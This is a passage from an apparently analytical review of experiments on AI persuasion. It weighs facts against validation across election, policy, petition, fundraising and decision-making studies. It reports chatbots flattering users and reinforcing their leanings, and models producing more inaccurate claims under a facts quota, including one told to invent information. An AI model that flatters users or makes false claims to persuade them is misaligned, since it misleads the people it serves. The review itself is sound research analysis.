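The no-facts instructions also removed more than facts. The ordinary AI was told to address voters' concerns and counter their arguments, and the no-facts AI was not. The coding shows that the no-facts AI asked fewer thought-provoking questions and rebutted fewer objections in advance. If a voter says that a tax cut is unfair to poor people, an AI could answer, without citing facts, that it is also unfair to take money from people who earned it. The no-facts AI was not supposed to make that argument either. Because the experiments removed facts, reasons and rebuttals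 together, their results can't show how much of the loss in persuasion came from each.

The conspiracy and election experiments had results that agree, which is reassuring, but the experiments are not fully independent. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on both, and the instructions for one were based on those for the other, so a shared flaw in the instructions could affect both results.

### Removing the personal touch

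The Polish version without personalisation comes closest to removing validation. The AI could not respond to the voter's concerns, views or background, or adjust its tone to their reactions. According to the coding, it built less rapport and did less empathetic listening, which Lin and colleagues define as including "validating perspectives". It also told fewer stories, but it still used facts.

This impersonal AI produced a gap of 8.4 points between the two candidates' sides, compared with 9.9 for the ordinary one. The difference of 1.6 points was not significant, but its confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9. Based on this result alone, the personal touch could account for more than half of the persuasion.

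Comparing the two restricted AIs directly is more informative. The impersonal AI with facts had an effect 6.2 points larger than the no-facts AI (8.4 versus 2.2). The published standard errors give an interval of about 2 to 10 points for this difference. So in these conversations, removing the facts reduced persuasion significantly more than removing the personal touch did.

That is stronger evidence for facts than either restricted AI provides alone, and it includes something close to the facts-only chatbot that Rathje's third experiment lacked. It is limited as a test of validation because the impersonal AI still briefly acknowledged each message and was still instructed to be positive and respectful. Responding to someone's concerns also differs from praising the person, since an AI can address exactly what a voter cares about without approving of anything they said.

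The experiment did not include an AI that was both impersonal and barred from using facts. If the two effects added up, its two sides would have ended 0.7 points apart (8.4 + 2.2 − 9.9). A result far from that would have shown that the effects interact.

The result goes against a large literature on how people persuade each other. The referee who asked for more experiments cited decades of research in which messages worked better when they were polite or matched the recipient's values. Lin and colleagues replied that a large effect did not require personalisation, but they left politeness for future work because every version of their AI was polite. Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, suspected that the AIs were courteous and factual only because they had been instructed to be. In Poland, the researchers therefore added an AI with no guidance on how to persuade. It used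 much the same strategies, though it told fewer stories, and was about as persuasive, with a gap of 8.1 points.

### Voters the AI agreed with

The researchers chose at random which candidate the AI favoured, so many voters talked with an AI that favoured the candidate they already supported. These conversations could reinforce a voter's existing preference. Nai and Vargiu pointed out that the American experiment was badly suited to studying reinforcement, because the AI encouraged its own candidate's supporters to vote and discouraged the other side's. Lin and colleagues agreed that this made persuasion and reinforcement hard to separate. In Canada and Poland, they told the AI not to try to change how likely opponents were to vote.

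For supporters, the ordinary AI and the no-facts AI resemble Rathje's two sycophantic chatbots. Both take the user's side and acknowledge their views, but only one gives evidence. Lin and colleagues' published regression coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much the facts added. The table shows how many points of support each AI's candidate lost when the AI couldn't use facts. It compares people who started one standard deviation from the average preference, either towards the AI's candidate or away from them.

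| AI's candidate | Loss among supporters | Loss among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Carney | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Poilievre | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Trzaskowski | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Nawrocki | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.8 |

Facts seem to have helped the AI keep or strengthen the support of people who already agreed with it, but less than half as much as they helped it win over opponents. The average effect for supporters, 2.0 points, has a margin of error of about the same size, so the evidence for it is only moderate. The calculation also assumes the effect changes in a straight line with people's starting preference. Many supporters began at or near the end of the scale, which would make reinforcement look weaker than it was.

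Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki AI appeared to backfire, and his supporters ended 3.3 points closer to Trzaskowski than they began. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who start at 100 can only stay there or move down. But the table compares people with the same starting preference, so regression to the mean should affect both groups alike, and the no-facts AI is still about 3 points behind. Hearing an argument made of metaphors may remind supporters how little they can say for their candidate.

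The same calculation for the impersonal AI shows no average loss among Polish supporters. But the margin of error is about 3 points, so the personal touch could have mattered as much to them as the facts did.

Supporters' intentions to vote don't settle the question. The ordinary pro-Trzaskowski AI made his supporters 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote than those who talked with the pro-Nawrocki AI. This effect was 3.6 points smaller without facts and 5.2 points smaller without personalisation, which on its own would suggest that rapport matters at least as much as facts for mobilising people. But the effect was also 6.0 points smaller with the AI that had no guidance on how to persuade, even though that AI behaved much like the ordinary one. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the restricted versions did slightly better than the ordinary AI. The 4.4-point estimate may have been too high,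 which would make the other versions look weak by comparison.

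## Counting factual claims, and what changes when the outcome is an action

The election experiments in Canada and Poland compared AIs that could cite facts with AIs that mostly couldn't. If facts are what change people's minds, an AI that gives more of them should be more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a far larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Several of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Two others, Hause Lin and David Rand, also worked on the election experiments, so the two projects are not fully independent.

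Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom took part in three experiments, many of them more than once, producing 76,977 sets of answers. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 stances and 19 language models, from a tiny open model to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

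Each AI received one of eight prompts at random:

| Prompt | Instruction to the AI |
|---|---|
| Information | Present lots of high-quality facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen to them before giving arguments |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
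| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the person's own moral values |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of the above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt persuaded people most, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with the control group, while the basic prompt moved them by 8.3. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

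To find out why the prompts differed, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from 668,823 AI messages. It found 466,769 claims. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages by hand, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the counts are accurate for other models' messages.

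The researchers then averaged the number of claims and the final opinions for each prompt. Prompts that produced more claims changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. People's reports of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern.

### An AI that listens first

Deep canvassing is the prompt closest to validation. Human canvassers developed it for doorstep conversations in which they ask people about their views and listen without rushing to argue. An AI that does this shows some understanding of the person but doesn't have to approve of their opinion.

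The prompt to open by listening was significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt, and more than 2.3 points less persuasive than the information prompt. So an AI that opens with facts is more persuasive than one that opens by listening, at least in a short text chat.

This is weaker evidence against validation than it seems. In a conversation of about seven turns, an AI that spends the first few asking questions has fewer left for arguments. The deep-canvassing AI may have done worse because it gave fewer facts, even if the listening itself helped. A fairer test would add the listening and keep the number of facts the same.

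The AI may also be a poor listener, or people may not believe that it is listening. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves stress that storytelling and deep canvassing were less effective when these models used them, which doesn't mean that they are less effective when people do.

In some conversations, the AI had the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it, and in later experiments it also had details such as their age and party. This personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The estimate is far more precise than the one for the impersonal AI in the Polish election experiment, but the two studies changed different things. Even without personal information, the British AIs could respond to what the participant wrote in the chat, while the impersonal Polish AI could not.

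In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking with it. GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points with a message and about 9 with a conversation. The difference could come from the give and take of a conversation, including any rapport the AI builds, or from the fact that a conversation can run much longer than 200 words and so has room for more facts.

### More claims, fewer of them true

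GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with the fact-checkers' ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did overall. The share was lower when the most persuasive models followed the information prompt.

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
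|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. By a rough calculation from these counts and the percentages in the table, the prompt at least doubled the number of accurate claims and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones.

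Rand's explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* is that an AI that has to meet a quota of facts will "run out of good ones" and fill the rest with worse ones. He doesn't think lies are more compelling than the truth.

The data mostly support him. Across all conditions, AIs that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to make information up, it was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not significant. This test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

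Persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off, either. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion hardly changed. An AI limited to true claims would therefore probably still persuade people, though none of the experiments tested one.

None of the eight prompts asked for balanced facts, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect depends on the facts being one-sided.

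### What the number of claims can't show

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the prompts at random, so they can say that the information prompt caused more persuasion than the basic one. They didn't assign the number of claims, though, and a prompt that asks for facts may also lengthen the replies or make the AI seem more expert.

A simplified case with length as the only complication shows how this affects the estimate of 0.30 points per claim. Let b be the effect of one more claim in a conversation of fixed length, c the effect of one more word, and λ the number of extra words that come with each extra claim. Comparing prompts then gives

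slope = b + cλ.

If words have no effect of their own, the slope is b and each claim itself adds 0.30 points. But suppose each claim adds 0.10 points and comes with 20 extra words, each of which adds 0.01 points. The slope is then 0.10 + 0.01 × 20, which is also 0.30, but two-thirds of the apparent effect of facts is due to length.

Apparent expertise could work the same way. Jillian Fisher, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that people may see machines as less fallible than humans. If she is right, a reply full of figures could persuade people who take in none of them, because it makes the AI look like an authority.

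The correlation of 0.77 is also based on only eight prompts. Its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be nearly perfect or very weak. The information prompt produced the most claims every time, and a single prompt far from the others can strongly influence a correlation.

The project's second experiment suggests that the number of claims leaves a lot of the persuasion unexplained. Some open models wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The selected replies must have been better in some other way, such as having clearer arguments, better-chosen facts or more warmth.

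Hackenburg and colleagues read the same result as support for their account, because the method that increased persuasion also increased the number of claims. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. These figures are high for such a crude measure, but they only measure correlation, and would be just as high if something else that accompanied the claims caused the persuasion.

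### Limiting the AI to human speed

To show that the amount of information matters, researchers need to change it directly. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, came closer to this. It reports four preregistered experiments in which people talked by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The AIs in the first three experiments had instructions to lead with information.

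The human persuaders in the first experiment included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore added an AI that wrote replies of about 51 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. They also invited 43 debaters back and gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

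| Comparison in the second experiment | Difference in persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI over coached debaters | 4.1 points | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Ordinary AI over limited AI | 4.2 points | 2.8 to 5.5 |
| Limited AI over coached debaters | 0.0 points | −1.7 to 1.6 |

The limits eliminated the AI's advantage. They also cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which is what the researchers had expected if facts were responsible for the advantage.

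This improves on comparing prompts, because the two AIs had the same strategy and the researchers assigned people to them at random. Something about the volume or speed of the AI's output causes a good part of its persuasiveness. But the experiment doesn't establish that facts are the cause, because the limited AI not only gave fewer facts but also wrote 83% fewer words per reply and made people wait. In terms of the formula above, the number of words changed even more than the number of claims.

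The number of claims doesn't explain the debaters' results very well. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, even though making two-thirds fewer claims had made the AI about 4 points less persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better facts, explained them better or got on better with the people they were talking to.

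Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AIs and humans are equally persuasive after adjusting for the number of claims. They found almost no difference when they excluded the limited AI. When they included it, humans were 1.4 points ahead, a result just short of significance (p = 0.07). They conclude that facts account for much of the AI's advantage. This is reasonable, but the limited AI fits this explanation least well of all the conditions.

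Participants also rated their conversation partner, and the table shows how the limits changed those ratings. The ratings are the closest the experiment comes to distinguishing information from validation.

| Rating | Change when the researchers limited the AI |
|---|---|
| Strength of the partner's arguments | about −11.8 points |
| How much the participant learned | about −11.8 points |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 points |
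| Enjoyment | −6.4 points |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 points |

The two ratings about information fell most, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the limits mainly affected information, not warmth. But ratings of feeling understood also fell, by more than half as much. With 51 words, an AI has less space both to give evidence and to acknowledge what someone has said, so part of the drop in persuasion could have come from weaker rapport.

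The ratings are also hard to interpret because people gave them after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind is likely to say the arguments were strong. Ratings of argument strength may have fallen partly because the limited AI persuaded fewer people.

Some separate evidence suggests that better listening wouldn't have made up for the missing facts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a recent study of video conversations in which high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not increase persuasion. The listeners were human, so the objection that people don't believe an AI is listening doesn't apply.

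The experiment moderately strengthens the causal case for information. Adding two more AIs would make that case much stronger. One would write 294 words per reply but make about 12 claims per conversation, filling the remaining space with explanation or conversation. The other would write full-length replies after a 92-second wait. Comparing each with the ordinary AI would show the separate effects of the claims and the speed.

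The most useful result for understanding hardened opinions may be that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already agreed more with the stance. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th. It was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). If the advantage comes from facts, extra facts have less effect on people who already agree, as seemed to be the case for candidates' supporters in the election experiments.

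### Signing a petition

All of these experiments measured people's stated opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also measured what people did. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom, an AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as proportional representation, facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

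The AI had a large effect. In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, people who talked with it were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. They also donated about 8 pence more to the organisation from their bonus. In the second experiment, with 9,950 participants, the AI increased signing by 19.7 percentage points.

That second experiment compared eight strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues give the exact effect on signing for four of them, and the effects of the other four must lie in between.

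| Strategy | What the AI did | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Led the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Aroused empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Described the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
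| Anticipated regret | Had the person imagine regretting inaction | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Showed how individual actions lead to measurable results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Gave facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

Giving people information on the issue was among the best strategies for raising their support for the petition, but the worst for getting them to sign it. Similarly, in the first experiment, information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but both increased signing by about the same amount.

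The researchers also found that, across the eight strategies, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with the change in support and at −0.16 with the increase in signing. In the first experiment, across 15 combinations of five models and three types of prompt, the correlations were 0.87 and −0.15.

Correlations based on so few points are imprecise. With eight strategies, the standard formula gives a 95% interval around −0.16 of about −0.78 to 0.61, so learning and signing could still have a fairly strong positive relationship. The interval for the first experiment is narrower, from −0.61 to 0.39, but this treats its 15 combinations as independent, which isn't quite right because they share models and prompts. The finding is credible because both experiments agree and the contrast with support is large.

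Random error probably didn't weaken the observed correlation much, even though the strategies differ by only 7.5 percentage points from best to worst. The differences between strategies were significant (p = 0.002), and a rough calculation from that test suggests about two-thirds of the variation was real. Error of that size would shrink a true correlation by only about a sixth.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives attitudes but not behaviour. The claim about behaviour goes a little too far, because even the issue-information strategy raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, about four-fifths of the average effect. Their results show that an AI gains no extra signatures by giving more facts than it otherwise would. It might still need some facts, though, since even with the other strategies it had to tell people what the petition was for.

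### What might move people to act

The researchers conclude that no single technique matters very much. Their combined strategy did best, but it beat the next one by only 2.5 percentage points, and they suspect that getting people to have the conversation at all is the harder problem. The participants were paid, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the results may not carry over to larger decisions.

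The last experiment in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* compared how well an AI and 18 professional canvassers raised money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the amount people gave out of a £1 bonus by 17.2 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence. The AI was told to use only information about what a donation achieves, but people also rated it higher than the canvassers on six other techniques, including planning and commitment, and found it more empathetic. The result therefore can't show whether the facts caused the extra donations. When the researchers offered participants another £1 a few months later, they found no lasting effect on donations.

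Validation doesn't appear to explain why people act either. In the petition experiment, the strategy closest to praise was identity labelling, which casts the person as someone who lives up to their values. It was not among the three most effective strategies for getting people to sign.

In exploratory analyses of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and changed behaviour mainly among people who already had. A check suggested that supporters' ratings being near the top of the scale didn't explain this. A chatbot that sides with its user is talking to a supporter, so it could lead that person to act on an opinion without making the opinion more extreme. An experiment that measured only extremity would not detect that effect.

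## Measuring both ingredients in whole conversations

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's minds and often told it how. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually get something less deliberate, such as a few friendly sentences with reasons on both sides. To study these answers, researchers can keep each conversation whole, score it for validation and one-sided facts, and compare the scores with what people do afterward.

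Conlon and Schwardmann did this with 1,510 American adults and about 10,000 conversations. They took 30 decisions from an earlier economics project, so they couldn't pick the ones most likely to give a dramatic result. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each. Most of the decisions could affect participants' pay, and seven had a correct answer.

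Each participant made ten decisions. After reading about one, they chose which of two options they were leaning towards, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away or to talk first with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o and had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each conversation opened with a prepared message that described the decision and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it before sending it. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

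### Scoring the answers

The researchers listed considerations in favour of each option, 201 in all. For the counting jobs, the pay is a reason to take more and the boredom is a reason to take fewer. Claude Sonnet 4 read every transcript and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised, including any that weren't on the list. From these marks, the researchers calculated

supporting share = supporting considerations / (supporting + opposing considerations).

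The ordinary chatbot told one participant who leaned towards taking more jobs that they would earn more and that the work was simple. It also warned that the work could be boring, stressful and more tedious than expected. Counting one more supporting point that wasn't on the list, the chatbot gave three considerations on each side, a supporting share of 50%. The participant took ten jobs.

Claude also rated, from 1 to 9, how much the chatbot agreed with the person and how critical or flattering it was. Research assistants checked 160 conversations by hand. Claude agreed with them on 79% of the considerations, while the assistants agreed with each other on 73%, and chance would give roughly 57%. For flattery, the correlation between Claude's ratings and the assistants' was only 0.45, so that score is much rougher.

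The supporting share is an imperfect measure of one-sided facts because it can also count validation. For example, "peace of mind" is on the list of reasons to keep money in savings, but a chatbot that tells a cautious person that peace of mind is worth a lot is also approving of their caution. The measure gives every consideration the same weight, however strong or familiar it is.

### Favouring the user while moderating their choice

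Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the difference in average choices between people who first leaned towards the higher option and those who first leaned towards the lower one. The table gives this difference, and a similar difference in people's confidence that their first leaning was in the right direction, both in standard deviations.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
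|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting share | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap in choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gap in confidence | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured people's leanings but still moderated their choices overall, closing about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one left the gap about as wide as it was without a chat. This difference is highly significant, and because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the extra sycophancy must have caused it.

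A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that individuals made less extreme choices. Someone who leaned towards sending nothing but then sent the full $3 also narrows the gap, even though their choice is as extreme as possible.

People who talked with a chatbot also had three more minutes to think than people who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this as an explanation because the effect depended on what the chatbot said, and was no larger for decisions that people spent longer on. This shows that thinking time isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. A comparison group that spent three minutes writing down their own thoughts would have tested whether it was.

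### Why a favourable answer can pull people back

An answer can lean towards the user's view and still give them more new points against it than for it. In an invented example, a chatbot raises six points for the user's view and four against. The user had already thought of 80% of the supporting points but only 30% of the opposing ones. The chatbot has therefore told them 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new points in favour and 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 new points against.

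Let s be the supporting share, a the proportion of supporting considerations that the user already knows, and b the proportion of opposing ones. The new points balance when

s(1 − a) = (1 − s)(1 − b).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, this happens at s = 0.78. Below that share, most of what is new to the user counts against their leaning.

The researchers didn't measure what people had already thought of, so these values of a and b are guesses, but the results follow a similar pattern. Across the 60 combinations of decision and chatbot, each extra percentage point of supporting share went with a change in polarisation that was 0.011 standard deviations higher. By a rough calculation, the fitted line reaches zero change in polarisation at a supporting share of about 80%.

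By the same formula, the result may not carry over to politics. On a familiar controversy, people may know the other side's arguments about as well as their own. If a equals b, the balance point falls to 50%, and any lean towards the user gives them more new support than new opposition. The effect could still be small, because they have already heard most of what either side has to say.

There is some direct evidence that people learned from the ordinary chatbot. On the seven decisions with a correct answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than without a chat. People also became more certain of their choices, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that they found the chat informative. This is weaker evidence, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 0.19 standard deviations on the decisions without a correct answer, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary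 one. On the decisions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy no more than the ordinary one did, and possibly less.

The more sycophantic chatbot also widened the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations without widening the gap in choices. We would expect this result if validation makes people surer of a view without making the view more extreme. But this chatbot also gave more one-sided considerations, which could have had the same effect.

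### What the experts expected

The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the results. 84.7% correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart.

Nearly three-quarters of the specialists who did expect the chatbot to narrow the gap in choices thought that sycophancy would backfire, so that more of it would narrow the gap further. Instead, sycophancy worked against the narrowing. Only six of the 249 predicted both the narrowing and sycophancy's effect on it.

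The specialists may have compared the chatbot with an impartial adviser, but the experiment compared it with no adviser. Someone left alone with their initial leaning may think of little except reasons for it. A chatbot with a supporting share of 62% could well be more balanced than that person's own thoughts.

### Whether flattery added anything

Conlon and Schwardmann analysed the supporting share, agreement and flattery together to see which best predicted polarisation. The table shows how much wider the gap in choices was when a conversation scored higher on each measure, apparently by one standard deviation.

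| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting share | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Agreement | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Flattery | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The supporting share was the best predictor with both chatbots. Flattery added nothing detectable in the ordinary chats (interval about −0.03 to 0.10), but it did add something in the more sycophantic chats (0.04 to 0.25). Flattery may matter only when there is a lot of it, but this is uncertain because the two estimates don't differ significantly.

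Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the substance of a conversation matters for behaviour. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that flattery is harmless. Flattery might look weak partly because its score is rough, but that can't be the whole explanation. Claude's agreement ratings matched the assistants' even less well (a correlation of 0.30) and still predicted polarisation better than flattery did in the ordinary chats.

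People didn't seem to want the extra sycophancy. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These differences are tiny, but both chatbots were friendly here, so the ratings fit the suspicion that people in the political experiments preferred agreeable chatbots mainly because the alternative argued with them.

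### What the scores gain and lose

The main gain from scoring whole conversations is realism. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 prepared opening messages, one for each decision and leaning, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. About two-thirds were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version.

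The drawback is that the researchers assigned people to a chatbot, not to a particular supporting share or amount of flattery. The more sycophantic instruction raised all three scores together, so even the randomised comparison can't separate their effects. Differences between individual conversations are even harder to interpret because users influence the replies they get, as when someone set on saving writes "rather safe than sorry" and the chatbot agrees.

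To deal with this, the researchers also scored just the chatbots' replies to the prepared opening messages, which participants' later remarks couldn't have affected. The relation with polarisation was weaker, at 0.007 standard deviations per percentage point instead of 0.011, but still significant. However, the decisions that drew one-sided first replies may have differed in other ways. For some of them, there may be less to say on the other side.

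Their data might allow a stronger test. About 86% of participants sent the prepared message without editing it, and a language model usually gives somewhat different replies to the same message. Two people who faced the same decision, leaned the same way and used the same chatbot could therefore have received first replies that differed by chance, one with more praise and the other with an extra opposing point. Comparing such people would come close to a randomised experiment using the chatbots' natural answers.

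The other solution is to assign the ingredients directly. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes a project under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that distinguishes "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery, reassurance and tone, from "numerical" sycophancy, in which the AI moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. The researchers plan to vary both and measure how far people's opinions shift and how good their decisions are. This should give firmer evidence about causes, but numerical sycophancy makes the answer less accurate, which isn't the same as selecting true facts that favour one side.

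### A spoken conversation about feminism

Frantzi and colleagues scored longer conversations about a more divisive subject. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for an average of ten minutes. The researchers either gave the model no position or instructed it to maintain one of the two positions if that position was tenable. They never instructed it to persuade anyone. The table compares each group's opinions with those of people who recorded their views without an AI, and shows how another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the transcripts.

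| Position given to GPT-4o | Shift in opinion | Gave new evidence | Addressed the person's own reasons | Sycophantic overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% | 98% |
| "Not far enough" | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| "Too far" | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% | 87% |

GPT-4o validated people in 94% to 99% of conversations whatever its position, so the presence of validation can't explain why one position shifted opinions more than twice as far as another. Evidence is a better candidate, since it was most common in the version that shifted opinions most. But the support for this is weak, because there were only three versions, and the one with no position shifted opinions about as far as the "too far" version while giving evidence less often. GPT-4o may also have had better arguments for one side. When it maintained that feminism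 had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed, and it changed the subject and hedged much more.

Validation may still have helped all three versions. With hardly any conversations that lacked it, the experiment can't show what happens without it.

For the last column, Gemini judged whether the conversation as a whole was sycophantic, meaning that it reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it. Conversations in which GPT-4o disagreed too softly to contest the person's view also counted. Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but their estimate of −0.05 points has an interval from about −0.54 to 0.44, which includes effects larger than the effect of a whole conversation with no set position. The estimate is imprecise because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic.

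This test would also miss most hardening, because opposite shifts by feminists and critics of feminism would largely cancel out. Frantzi and colleagues also ran a more informative test of whether the effect of sycophancy depended on where people started. Hardening would make the coefficient positive, but it was −0.13, with an interval from about −0.31 to 0.05. At the top of that range, sycophancy would push someone who started three points from the middle only about 0.15 points further out. This is moderate evidence against a large hardening effect, weakened because the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random.

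People whose conversations Gemini coded as sycophantic felt more in agreement with the AI, felt better about the conversation and found the AI more persuasive. So the coding captured something people noticed, although GPT-4o may have been more sycophantic to people who already agreed with it. If sycophancy makes an AI seem persuasive without changing opinions, asking people whether it persuaded them is a poor way to measure whether their opinions changed.

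### What chatbots do unprompted

Both experiments used models from one company. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models from different companies: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. The researchers turned 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums into opening questions and had a language model play the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. For comparison, they instructed the chatbot to persuade in half of the 6,000 simulated conversations and gave no such instruction in the other half. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the audited models, to search the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

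The five models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, without being told to persuade. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of replies, framing in 34.3% and encouragement in 19.6%. In popular human replies to the same Reddit posts, logical appeals appeared in 22.6%, and people relied more on negative emotion and personal experience. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence than average, and Qwen3 used more affirmation and positive emotion.

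The near-universal figure is a poor measure of how hard the models try to influence people, because almost any explanation contains a logical appeal. The rate was highest, at 82%, in a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The audit also didn't record which side the evidence favoured or whether the replies would have changed a real person's mind, so it can't show how one-sided the models were.

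Its most useful finding is how much the mixture depends on the subject. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies and was the technique that differed most from its overall average. Compliments and affirmation were also much more common than average. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly talked about small decisions, for which a chatbot can offer many considerations. Approval can make up far more of the answer to a personal problem, so flattery's weak effect on small decisions may be a poor guide to its effect on personal problems.

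## Personal advice, where approval is the message

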